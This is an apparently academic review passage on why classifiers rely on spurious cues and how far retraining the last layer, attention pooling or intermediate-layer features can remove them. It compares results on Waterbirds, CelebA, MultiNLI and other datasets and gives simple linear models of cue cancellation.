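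A simpler approach is to search for a suitable layer. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model improves on multiple-choice questions when neurons associated with dataset-specific shortcuts are removed from a single layer. The layer and the number of neurons are chosen by the pruned model's accuracy on a small set of examples. Like the search over blocks in surgical fine-tuning, this does not show where the shortcut began.

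A unit can respond strongly to a cue without being a useful place to intervene. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), Muhumuza and Kalenzi found an attention head in an image model that focused on the corner text in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. Painting over the text shifted the head's attention towards the lungs. But when they switched off the same head in a version trained for diagnosis, predictions changed in 4.9% of the X-rays where the head focused on the text and 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more heads changed predictions in 9.8% and 11.7% of these groups, respectively.

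Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other units carry the same information, so removing a few makes no specific difference. The results fit equally well with the possibility that the diagnostic model did not use the text at all. The head already behaved this way in a model trained on ordinary photographs, which could not have learned any link between hospital text and disease. The head may just respond to high contrast. The behavior persisted in 121 of the 123 affected images after further training of all the layers on chest X-rays, but that training did not make the text uninformative, so it did not test a repair with clean data.

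## When does retraining only the last layer fail to remove a spurious cue?

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, a last layer trained on clean data removed all but 12% to 33% of the extra error caused by a spurious cue. A new last layer can only recombine the features it receives, so its success depends on how those features encode the core information and the cue, and on the examples used to train it.

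### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of last-layer retraining deep feature reweighting. They fit the new last layer on equal numbers of held-out examples from every group. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, called an $\ell_1$ penalty, sets many weights to exactly zero. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

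The table compares the worst-group accuracy, in per cent, of deep feature reweighting with that of group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where it does worst. Group DRO requires group labels for every training example, while deep feature reweighting requires them only for the held-out data. Two of the datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments, contain text. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the cue is a word such as "no" or "never". In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the cue is any mention of certain demographic groups.

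| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Retraining one layer thus did about as well as a method that trains the whole network. However, average accuracy on Waterbirds with the groups in their training proportions fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had been a reliable cue for most of those images.

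### Why the held-out data must be balanced

Earlier work had found that retraining the last layer could help even when the held-out data had the same group imbalance as the training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) first tested the explanation that ordinary training squeezes the features of each class towards a single point, which the majority group dominates, and that retraining on unseen images then finds a boundary with a wider margin. The experiments supported neither part of this explanation. The features had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and the retrained layer had not reached the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps.

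They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training and held-out sets, while keeping the amount of data fixed. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ordinary networks on the held-out examples. Retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it tended to do harm when the held-out set was less balanced.

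For a fixed group balance in the held-out set, worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining correlated with accuracy after ordinary training. The average correlation was 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only about 0.75 on CelebA. Equal groups are not always ideal, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI dropped as the groups approached equal size.

Hill and colleagues argue that some methods balance the groups indirectly, even though they seem to work without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma p}$ (with a further correction for class size), where $p$ is the probability the original network gave to the correct answer. With $\gamma = 3$, an image that got a probability of 0.1 counts eleven times as much as one that got 0.9. The network is more likely to misclassify images with a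 misleading cue, so those images tend to get more weight.

Retraining the last layer leaves the cue in place if the cue still predicts the label in the held-out data. Balancing the data removes this correlation, but the new layer must also be able to predict the label without the cue. Hill and colleagues do not establish how the layer does this.

### What a linear head can cancel

A simple model helps here. Let $c$ be the core signal in an image and $s$ the spurious one, and suppose the features are

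$$h = a\,c + b\,s + \text{noise}.$$

The vectors $a$ and $b$ list how strongly each feature responds to the core signal and to the cue. A head with weights $w$ produces the score

$$w \cdot h = (w \cdot a)\,c + (w \cdot b)\,s + w \cdot \text{noise}.$$

The head removes the cue if $w \cdot b = 0$, and it still uses the core signal if $w \cdot a \neq 0$. Such a head exists unless $a$ is a multiple of $b$ (including $a = 0$). A head can therefore remove the cue even when every feature mixes it with the core signal. For example, if $a = (1, 1)$ and $b = (1, -1)$, both features respond equally strongly to the core signal and the cue, but their average contains only the core signal.

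Cancelling the cue amplifies noise when the cue's direction is close to the core signal's. Let the core direction be $a = (1, 1)$ and the cue direction be $b = (1, 0.9)$, which are only three degrees apart. The head $w = (-0.9, 1)$ cancels the cue, since $-0.9 + 0.9 = 0$, but it keeps only $-0.9 + 1 = 0.1$ of the core signal. Restoring the core signal to full strength requires the weights $(-9, 10)$, which have length 13.5. Without the need to cancel the cue, the shortest weights that give the full core signal are $(0.5, 0.5)$, with length 0.71. If the noise is independent and equally large in each feature, the noise in the score is proportional to the length of the weights, so cancelling the cue makes it 19 times larger.

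Whether that matters depends on how much noise there was to begin with. Suppose $c$ and $s$ are independent and each is $+1$ or $-1$, and the noise in each feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1. The table compares three heads, all scaled to give the full core signal. The last one minimises the mean squared error on unlimited, perfectly balanced data.

| Head | Weights | Remaining cue signal | Accuracy when the cue agrees (%) | Accuracy when the cue misleads (%) |
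|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no account of the cue | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.95 | 100 | 76 |
| Cancels the cue exactly | (−9, 10) | 0 | 77 | 77 |
| Fits balanced data best | (−2.7, 3.7) | 0.63 | 100 | 79 |

Even unlimited balanced data do not guarantee that the head will drop the cue. The best-fitting head keeps 63% of the cue, because removing that part would add more error through noise than it would prevent. It also has higher worst-group accuracy than the head that cancels the cue completely.

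With a tenth of the noise, the best-fitting head keeps only 2% of the cue and makes almost no errors. A wide network can achieve the same effect, since averaging a hundred copies of each feature with independent noise would cut the noise tenfold. How well retraining the last layer removes the cue depends on the size of the part of $a$ perpendicular to $b$, relative to the noise.

On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This gives some support for treating the two signals as additive and suggests that the network processes them almost independently, but it does not measure how far apart their directions are.

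### When the features or the data are inadequate

Retraining the last layer cannot recover a core feature that the backbone never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images of a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck, where the vehicle was the core feature. When the digit matched the vehicle in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer recognised the vehicles almost as well as a network trained without the digits. When the digit always matched, the new last layer did about as well as one added to a network trained only on digits, which reached 61%.

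The outcome was better with coloured digits, where the network had to sort digits into five classes and colour was the spurious cue. A network trained without the correlation between colour and class reached 94.5% worst-group accuracy.

| How often the colour matched the class | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
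| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

A perfect correlation therefore made last-layer retraining less effective here but did not make it fail completely. The contrast with the vehicles fits the explanation that a network is less likely to learn the core feature when the cue is much simpler.

Retraining only the last layer can also fail when the training set is small. In networks that weren't pretrained on ImageNet, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 6.9% to 53.9%. On CelebA, which has over 30 times as many training images, worst-group accuracy after retraining was 85.0%.

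The balanced sample can also be too small. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the head on 2,048 features using about 500 balanced images, which many different heads could fit perfectly. Without the $\ell_1$ penalty, worst-group accuracy dropped from 92.9% to 87.7%. But the penalty makes it harder to cancel a cue that shares features with the core signal. In the example above, the absolute weights sum to 19 for the head that cancels the cue and to 1 for the head that doesn't. The penalty works best when some features carry mainly the cue and the head can drop them.

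Retraining the last layer can also fail when the features combine the signals nonlinearly. Suppose one feature equals $s$ and another equals the product $cs$, with both signals again $+1$ or $-1$. No information about $c$ is missing, since multiplying the two features gives $c$. But for either value of $c$, the linear score $w_0 + w_1 s + w_2 cs$ averages to $w_0$ over the two values of $s$. The score therefore cannot be positive for both images with $c = 1$ and negative for both with $c = -1$, because $w_0$ would have to be both positive and negative.

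Retraining more layers could solve that problem, but it also requires more data. When Kirichenko and colleagues reset parts of the network to random weights and retrained them on the balanced Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was 93.1% for the last layer, 90.7% for the last block and 35.6% for the whole network. Resetting the weights is a harsher test than fine-tuning, which starts from the trained weights.

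### When averaging merges separate regions

*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) traces part of the difficulty to global average pooling, the step just before the last layer. The final convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 produces 512 feature maps, each a grid of responses to some pattern at different places in the image. Pooling replaces each grid with its mean, so the last layer receives one number per map instead of separate values for different places.

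Their main test used images with a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. The photograph determined the class, and the digit matched it in 95% of the training images. To measure how much each half affected a network $f$, they replaced the photograph with one from another image while leaving the digit alone, and added up the absolute changes in the outputs. This gives $E_{\text{core}}$. Replacing only the digit gives $E_{\text{spu}}$. The core share is then

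$$\text{mean}_x\left[\frac{E_{\text{core}}(x)}{E_{\text{core}}(x) + E_{\text{spu}}(x)}\right] \times 100\%.$$

If changing the photograph alters the outputs by 3 and changing the digit alters them by 1, the core share for that image is 75%.

Whole feature maps had core shares around 50%, but single positions within a map often had shares close to 0% or 100%. The same map responded to digits in one place and to photographs in another, and averaging over positions mixed the two responses. For example, if a map's four positions have responses $(s, s, c, c)$, where $s$ is the response to the spurious cue and $c$ the response to the core feature, their mean is $(s + c)/2$, while a weighted mean with weights $(0, 0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ would give $c$ alone.

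Chew and Wang therefore replace the plain mean with attention pooling, a weighted mean whose weights depend on the image. The module compares the features at each position with a set of learned vectors, called queries, and gives more weight to positions whose features match a query. A first round of attention adapts the queries to the image, and a second produces the features for the last layer. The module gets no explicit information about position, so it must select regions by their content. Chew and Wang train it together with a new last layer on 1,000 balanced images, with the rest of the network frozen.

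The table gives the core share of the final outputs. Its last column gives a second measure, the share of a Grad-CAM heat map that falls on the photograph. The heat map marks the image regions that most influenced the prediction.

| Parts retrained on balanced images | Core share of outputs (%) | Share of heat map on photograph (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 66.8 |
| Last layer | 81.6 | 70.0 |
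| Last layer and an extra dense layer | 83.0 | 82.5 |
| Last layer and last convolutional layer | 85.7 | 79.6 |
| Last layer and attention pooling | 95.2 | 95.8 |
| Whole network trained with uninformative digits | 95.6 | 91.0 |

On both measures, attention pooling did about as well as, or better than, a network trained without the misleading cue. It also beat retraining the last convolutional layer, which has far more weights, so the number of adjustable weights does not explain its advantage. When Chew and Wang trained the same module to identify the digit instead, the core share was only 6.1%. The frozen feature maps evidently kept both kinds of information in a form the module could separate.

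The extra dense layer, which could have undone some nonlinear mixing, raised the core share of the outputs by only 1.4 points over retraining the last layer alone, but it raised the heat-map share by 12.5 points. It is therefore unclear how much nonlinear mixing contributed to the problem.

Chew and Wang also infer too much from the core shares of single features. In the linear model, $b = (1, -1)$ and $b = (1, 0.9)$ both give core shares of about 50% in each feature when $a = (1, 1)$. A head can remove the cue without amplifying the noise in the first case, but must amplify it greatly in the second. The outputs after retraining are better evidence because they show what the head achieved. Part of the head's shortfall may still come from the small sample, since 1,000 balanced images provide only ten for each of the 100 combinations of class and digit.

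### How much accuracy does attention pooling add?

Chew and Wang compared the methods on six datasets, using a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. They report average accuracy over all minority-group images, where the cue conflicts with the label, so it can be higher than worst-group accuracy. Spawrious, which contains computer-generated pictures of dog breeds, and SpuCo-Animals, which has four classes of animals, both use misleading backgrounds. UrbanCars has two cues, the background and a nearby object. The last column gives the best result from methods that use the group label of every training image.

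| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Attention pooling and last layer retrained | Best method using training groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits above photographs | 67.5 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 78.9 |
| Spawrious | 89.2 | 94.6 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| Waterbirds | 67.4 | 73.3 | 74.6 | 76.7 |
| SpuCo-Animals | 39.8 | 63.2 | 67.1 | 65.4 |
| CelebA | 90.8 | 96.2 | 97.4 | 95.0 |
| UrbanCars | 73.0 | 87.1 | 89.7 | 82.2 |

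Retraining only the last layer produced most of the improvement, 10.4 points on average. Attention pooling added another 2.7 points and had the higher average on every dataset, but each figure comes from three runs, and the 1.2-point gain on CelebA is about as large as the variation between runs. Chew and Wang report that attention pooling kept its advantage over last-layer retraining with a larger ResNet, with pretrained weights and with a weaker correlation.

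In the first row, attention pooling raised the core share from 81.6% to 95.2% but increased accuracy by only 3.4 points. The model still misclassified about a fifth of the minority images after the digit had lost nearly all its influence, so most of the remaining errors probably came from difficulty in recognising the photographs.

Chew and Wang argue that attention pooling helps by selecting regions, so it should not help when the core feature and the cue occupy the same pixels. They tested this with coloured digits, and attention pooling performed about the same as retraining the last layer alone, which supports their explanation. Last-layer retraining can still work in this setting, because shape and colour can affect the features in different directions even when they share every pixel. In Kirichenko and colleagues' version of the task, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%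 at a spurious correlation of 95%.

### Skin lesions and coloured patches

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers created the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant images. They then retrained the last layer on 240 images, 60 from each of the four groups (benign or malignant, with or without a patch). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

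| Group | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before retraining. After retraining, the worst group was benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%, so by the usual definition worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points rather than 21.

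The patch may not have been the main problem in the original network, which recognised malignant lesions about equally well with and without one. Its training data also contained more than seven times as many benign lesions as malignant ones, and that imbalance alone could have made it miss cancers. After retraining, the network was more accurate on images with patches than on those without, in both classes. This may be because every patch on a malignant lesion, in both the retraining and test data, had been pasted on. The new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, which would be a new spurious cue.

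Le and colleagues also looked at which part of the image individual features responded to. Some responded to the lesion, others to the patch or the surrounding skin. A third type responded to the lesion when there was no patch but switched to the patch when one was present. The retrained layer gave zero weight to 96% of the features but kept some of this third type. These features do not fit the linear model because their response to the lesion depends on whether there is a patch.

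These maps come from selected examples and show where a feature responds, not how much it changes the diagnosis. Le and colleagues caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not apply to other data. The experiment gives good reason to check every group after retraining, but weaker evidence that mixed features caused the remaining errors.

### Evidence for separate subnetworks

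Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found a much cleaner separation in artificial data, where each input is a list of $+1$s and $-1$s. In one experiment, the product of ten of these numbers gives the label, and the product of four others is a cue that agrees with the label 90% of the time. The cue is easier to learn because it involves fewer numbers.

Almost all the hidden units in their two-layer network specialised. One set developed large weights on the numbers that made up the cue, and another on the numbers that determined the label. Retraining the last layer on balanced data greatly reduced the weights on the first set relative to the second. In the linear model, this corresponds to $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, where removing the cue loses none of the label signal.

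Their theory also explains why the core features may be missing when the correlation is perfect. Suppose the cue agrees with the label with probability $\lambda$, and part of the network already makes the best possible predictions from the cue alone. The gradient for learning the core feature in the rest of the network is then only $4\lambda(1 - \lambda)$ times as large as it would be without the correlation. This factor is 0.36 at $\lambda = 0.9$, about 0.04 at 0.99 and zero at 1. In their experiments with unlimited fresh data, the network still learned the core feature perfectly at $\lambda = 0.99$, but much more slowly. A network with limited data may never fully learn it.

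Qiu and colleagues report a similar separation in image classifiers. They retrained the last layer once to predict the core feature and once to predict the cue, and very few features had large weights in both versions. This result is harder to interpret, because two versions that each use few features will rarely overlap, even if the features are chosen at random. If each used a random 5% of 512 features, they would share only about one. A feature can also respond to both the core feature and the cue without receiving a large weight in both versions.

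### Which conditions explain the disagreement?

The artificial data made the core and spurious features easy to separate. Each feature came from its own set of input numbers, and every hidden unit had its own weight for each number. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that features in real data may not be so completely separate. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so one feature map can respond to both a digit at the top and a photograph at the bottom, and average pooling then combines those responses. But pooling cannot be the whole explanation, because the ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues repaired so well on Waterbirds uses it too.

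Pretraining and the size of the task probably explain much of the remaining difference. The ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, had to distinguish two classes and used over 100 balanced images per group. Chew and Wang's network started from random weights and, in the test with digits and photographs, had ten classes and 100 groups. Starting from random weights with so many classes and groups makes it harder to learn good core features and to train a last layer that uses them without the cue.

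The studies also judge success differently. Kirichenko and colleagues look for high worst-group accuracy, while Chew and Wang, and Le and colleagues, also check whether the cue still has any influence. A network can have high worst-group accuracy and still be influenced by the cue. In the linear example, the best-fitting head has the highest worst-group accuracy of the three but keeps 63% of the cue.

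The apparent benefit of retraining the last layer also depends on how the original network was trained. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned whole networks on data with unequal class sizes. Showing the smaller class more often, or giving it more weight in the loss, eventually made worst-group accuracy collapse on CelebA and CivilComments. Discarding examples from the larger class worked better on CelebA but worse on Waterbirds, where it kept only about 56 of the 184 images of landbirds on water. Hill and colleagues later found that retraining the last layer could restore networks weakened by a poor choice of balancing method. The features were apparently intact, so in those cases a large gain from retraining reflects a badly trained original last layer.

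LaBonte and colleagues also found that features tend to be more scattered in minority groups than in majority groups of the same class, even when the classes are balanced. In the linear model, this resembles extra noise in the images where the cue misleads. That noise would make errors on those images more likely under any head, but the scatter does not show whether the core and cue directions lie close together.

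The clearest case of frozen features limiting what last-layer retraining can achieve comes from Kirichenko and colleagues' work on texture. ImageNet classifiers tend to recognise objects by texture, where people use shape. When the two conflicted, an ordinary ResNet-50 followed shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on 1.2 million stylised images, in which texture no longer predicted the class, raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the stylised images gave 81.4%. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the difference, because the last layer was retrained on so many images.

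## Can earlier layers supply what the last layer has lost?

If a middle layer represents an object's shape and a later layer discards it, a new head on the final features can't recover it, but a classifier attached to the middle layer might. Using earlier layers helps most when the new images are very unlike the training data, or when few of them are available for training. When balanced data are plentiful, it has added less than three points over last-layer retraining on Waterbirds and CelebA.

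### Why training lets a network drop useful information

The training loss depends only on the final scores, so training does not push a layer to pass on information that does not improve them. Suppose a network with two classes gives an image of a bird the margin $m$, which is positive when the correct class scores higher. The usual loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which falls as $m$ rises, with a slope of size $1/(1 + e^m)$. The slope's size is 0.5 when $m = 0$, but only 0.007 if the background alone already gives a margin of 5. In that case, a layer that stopped passing on the bird's shape would barely increase the loss on that image.

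Images with a misleading background do push the network to keep information about shape, since the force is 0.993 at a margin of −5. But there are few such images, or none if the background always matches the label, and a large network can memorise them one by one.

A core feature may also be missing because no layer learned it, in which case earlier layers cannot supply it. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) argues that simple features appear in early layers, spread through the later ones and keep those layers from learning more complex ones. Qiu and colleagues found that an easier cue slows the learning of the core feature, and *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this for a two-layer network.

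Some of the loss does not depend on training. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) tried to read colour, shape and texture from networks with random weights. In AlexNet, an older convolutional network, a simple classifier could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer, and shape more easily than texture. All three were harder to read from the later layers.

### Selecting features from every layer

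Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022), in *Head2Toe*, train one linear classifier on features from all the layers of a frozen network. They first average each layer's responses over patches of the image and scale each layer's features to the same overall length. Even then, a ResNet-50 can supply 1.7 million features, far too many to fit on a small sample, so they add a penalty called group lasso:

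$$\sum_i s_i, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\sum_j w_{ij}^2},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects feature $i$ to class $j$. A feature with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 for two classes has a score of 0.5. Because the penalty treats all of a feature's weights as a group, it tends to push out whole features instead of scattered weights. Evci and colleagues then keep the features with the highest scores and train a new classifier on those alone. Cross-validation decides how many to keep.

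One study tested a network trained on ImageNet on 19 new tasks with 1,000 labelled images each. It measured each task's closeness to ImageNet as the accuracy of last-layer retraining minus the accuracy of a network trained from scratch. Adding features from one earlier layer helped more on tasks further from ImageNet, with a rank correlation of −0.75 between closeness and improvement. The average improvement was 3.5% when the best layer for each task was chosen by test accuracy. But adding the same number of final-layer features from a second ImageNet network came within 1% of this result, so much of the average gain may come from having more features. The study's full method matched fine-tuning on average and did better on the tasks least like ImageNet.

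### All-layer features and spurious cues

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, combined Head2Toe with last-layer retraining. They trained a ResNet-50 on the usual unbalanced data, used balanced data to select features from all its layers, and fitted a new classifier to those features on balanced images not used to train the backbone. They also tried retuning only the normalisation layers. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent over five runs, with reported margins in brackets. HAM10000 is a collection of skin-lesion images.

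| Dataset | Last layer retrained | Normalisation retuned | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 (0.7) | 85.5 (0.7) | 88.6 (0.5) |
| HAM10000 | 67.3 (2.6) | 53.6 (2.8) | 69.7 (1.8) |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 (0.4) | 89.0 (0.4) | 90.9 (0.5) |

The evidence is mixed. The gain on CelebA is well outside the margins, but the one on HAM10000 is not. The loss on Waterbirds is about as clear as the gain on CelebA, though Hameed and colleagues describe the result as very close to last-layer retraining. Their method had more settings to tune, which may account for some of its advantage. Retuning the normalisation layers had the lowest average on all three datasets, though only by half a point on CelebA.

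Most of the features selected with balanced data came from deep layers, so most of the useful information had survived close to the end of the network. With unbalanced data, the method selected more features from early layers. Hameed and colleagues suggest this is because early layers contain strong spurious features, which still predict the label when the data are unbalanced.

Other work also finds spurious cues in early layers. *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (2023) uses the mistakes of classifiers attached to early layers to identify images on which a network relies too much on a spurious feature. In *SpurAudio* (2026), a test of sound recognition with misleading backgrounds, changing the background lowered accuracy even for classifiers on the first layer. Accuracy fell less at intermediate layers (at most 3.2 points with one example per class) than at the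 final features (about 10 points), but the intermediate layers also gave lower accuracy overall.

### Classifiers on a single intermediate layer

*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, by Uselis and Oh, uses a simpler method, fitting a linear classifier to one layer at a time. Besides corrupted CIFAR images, it covers coloured digits, Waterbirds, CelebA, a harder version called MultiCelebA, and four sets of unusual ImageNet-style images. The table compares the final features with those of the best earlier layer, again by worst-group accuracy.

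| Dataset | Final features, source data | Earlier layer, source data | Final features, balanced data | Earlier layer, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| CelebA | 56.0 | 82.0 | 88.6 | 89.7 |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8 | 46.0 | 76.4 | 79.6 |

A classifier trained on source data did much better with features from earlier layers than with the final ones. But on CelebA the final features still contained the necessary information, because a classifier trained on balanced data reached 88.6% with them. The 26-point gap must therefore come mainly from how the classifier uses the features when the training data contain the cue. Uselis and Oh suggest that the final features are too specialised to the training set, possibly because the network memorised its minority images. In support of this, they found that minority test images lay unusually far from training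 images of the same group in the final features, and less so in earlier ones.

Uselis and Oh used labelled target images to choose the layer and the settings, so their results from source data also relied on some target data. For the ImageNet-style images, they made these choices using the test images themselves. Even so, earlier layers added only about two points on silhouettes and on images with conflicting shape and texture, and less than one point on the other two sets.

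On corrupted images, a classifier trained on the source data gained two to five points on CIFAR-10 and one to three on CIFAR-100. When the training data also included corrupted images, the ResNet-18 gained 6.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100, while a vision transformer gained 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and lost 0.2 on CIFAR-100.

The best layer had no simple relationship to the kind of shift. The ResNets had eight layers before the head. With target data, the sixth was best for coloured digits, MultiCelebA and corrupted CIFAR-10, and the seventh was best for corrupted CIFAR-100. On Waterbirds, the seventh and eighth were nearly tied, at 94.0% and 93.9%.

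### The tunnel effect

Late layers can lose information even without a spurious cue. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) attached a linear classifier to every layer of networks trained on small images. In a 19-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, the classifier on the seventh layer reached 95% of the final accuracy. A ResNet-34 reached that level at layer 20 on CIFAR-10 and at layer 29 on CIFAR-100. Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel.

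Inside the tunnel, images of the same class move closer together. The features also vary in fewer independent directions, down to about ten for CIFAR-10, which is enough to separate its ten classes. These changes barely improve accuracy on the original task and reduce it on others. When Masarczyk and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 networks to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100, accuracy usually peaked just before the tunnel and then fell. Training on fewer classes made the tunnel longer.

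By that reasoning, networks trained on two classes, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, should be especially prone to tunnels. But Hill and colleagues found that the features of such networks had not collapsed. The tunnel experiments also test networks on classes they never had to tell apart. A core feature, by contrast, still helps the network classify training images in which the cue points to the wrong class.

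In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed that the tunnel effect is not universal. They trained 64 networks and measured how well each layer's features worked on other datasets. In 39 networks, the final features achieved less than 80% of the best layer's accuracy, but in four they achieved at least 95%. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised this percentage from 64% to 78% on average. Going from 11 to 17 layers in one architecture lowered the average from 89% to 69%. Spreading a fixed total of 10,000 training images over more classes greatly weakened the tunnel effect.

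Only two of eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet had tunnels. Both were ResNet-50s, and their tunnels were weak. Harun and colleagues conclude that sufficiently diverse training data can prevent tunnels altogether, although they did not test datasets with spurious cues.

Besides diversity, the size of a network's scores at the start of training also matters. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, produced tunnels by making these scores small. The network must then enlarge its scores greatly to become confident, and it does so partly by lining up the strongest directions of successive layers, so that their effects multiply. If each of ten layers stretches one direction by a factor of 1.5 and another by 1.1, the first grows 58-fold and the second only 2.6-fold, so a few directions come to dominate the features. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet,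 starting with small scores increased the relative drop in accuracy between the best layer and the last, measured on a new dataset, from 5% to 22%.

Large pretrained transformers show a similar pattern. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 images using features from 15 vision models, then tested them on corrupted images. As the corruption became more severe, the best location for extracting features moved to earlier layers and its advantage grew. Across all their datasets, using the best location reduced errors by 15.7% for the models with the least pretraining data and 7.6% for those with the most. These figures are upper limits because Odonnat and colleagues chose each location by its test accuracy. They also caution that the models differ in more than the amount of pretraining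 data.

They also found that depth is only part of the explanation. Each transformer layer performs several operations, and researchers normally read only the result of the last one. Reading the final layer two operations earlier, just after the nonlinear function in its MLP, recovered 42% of the possible gain on average, compared with 32% for choosing the best layer and reading its usual output. That earlier point generally has more features, which may be part of the reason.

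### Reading a layer and retraining it

Reading from an earlier layer means training a new classifier on its features without changing any weights in the backbone. If the classifier uses only one layer, the layers above that one can be removed. Retraining a layer lets it compute new features, which the layers above then process. The best layer to retrain can therefore be the wrong one to read from. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Lee and colleagues got the best results by retraining the first block, whereas the sixth of eight layers was the best one to read from. The first layers are a good place to correct noise, but their features are too simple for a linear classifier to recognise an object.

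The two approaches are more alike when fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Evci and colleagues show that the fine-tuned output is then approximately

$$F(x; w^*) \approx F(x; w) + \sum_i c_i(x)\, h_i(x),$$

where $w$ and $w^*$ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, $h_i$ are the existing features from all layers, and $c_i$ depend on how the weights changed. If each $c_i$ were the same for every image, fine-tuning would amount to adding a linear classifier on those features. In general they differ, so fine-tuning can use the same feature differently in different images.

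Fine-tuning can also make information from the middle of a network available at the last layer. Odonnat and colleagues compared the layers of a model before and after fine-tuning it on data very different from its pretraining data. Predictions from the middle layers were the most accurate before fine-tuning, but afterwards accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer.

### How to tell discarded from entangled information

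When last-layer retraining works poorly, the core feature may never have formed, a later layer may have discarded it, or it may still be present but entangled with the cue. Tsoy and Konstantinov's measure of core feature forgetting does not distinguish these cases. Training linear and nonlinear probes at every depth on plenty of balanced images could distinguish them.

| Where probes can read the core feature | Likely explanation |
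|---|---|
| At no depth | The network never learned it |
| At a middle layer, but not at the end with either kind of probe | Later layers discarded it |
| At the end, but only with a nonlinear probe | It is mixed nonlinearly with other information |
| At the end with a linear probe, but only after many examples | It is present but faint, or close to the cue's direction |

The nonlinear probes have to be small, since a large enough probe attached to the pixels would be a new network. Running the same probes on an untrained network would show how much they can decode without learned features, and running them on a network trained on balanced data would show how much they can decode from a good backbone.

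The best evidence that the last layer discards information comes from corrupted images, not spurious cues. For the ResNet-18 on corrupted CIFAR-10, Uselis and Oh obtained 75.7% accuracy with a linear probe on the sixth layer and 70.3% with one on the final features. A small nonlinear probe on the final features reached only 71.0%. The sixth layer has eight times as many features, but it was still more accurate when they reduced both layers to 512 features, at 74.6% compared with 69.9%.

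*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) uses group labels to learn a linear transformation that separates the entangled core and spurious parts of a network's final features. A linear classifier trained on the core part had significantly better worst-group accuracy. Because the transformation is linear, this classifier is also linear in the original features, so those features must already have contained the information it used.

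This may be the more common case on the standard datasets. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer on several image and text datasets. Features from ordinary training did nearly as well as features from methods designed to resist spurious cues, while the architecture and pretraining mattered a great deal. The success of attention pooling on frozen feature maps supports the same conclusion.

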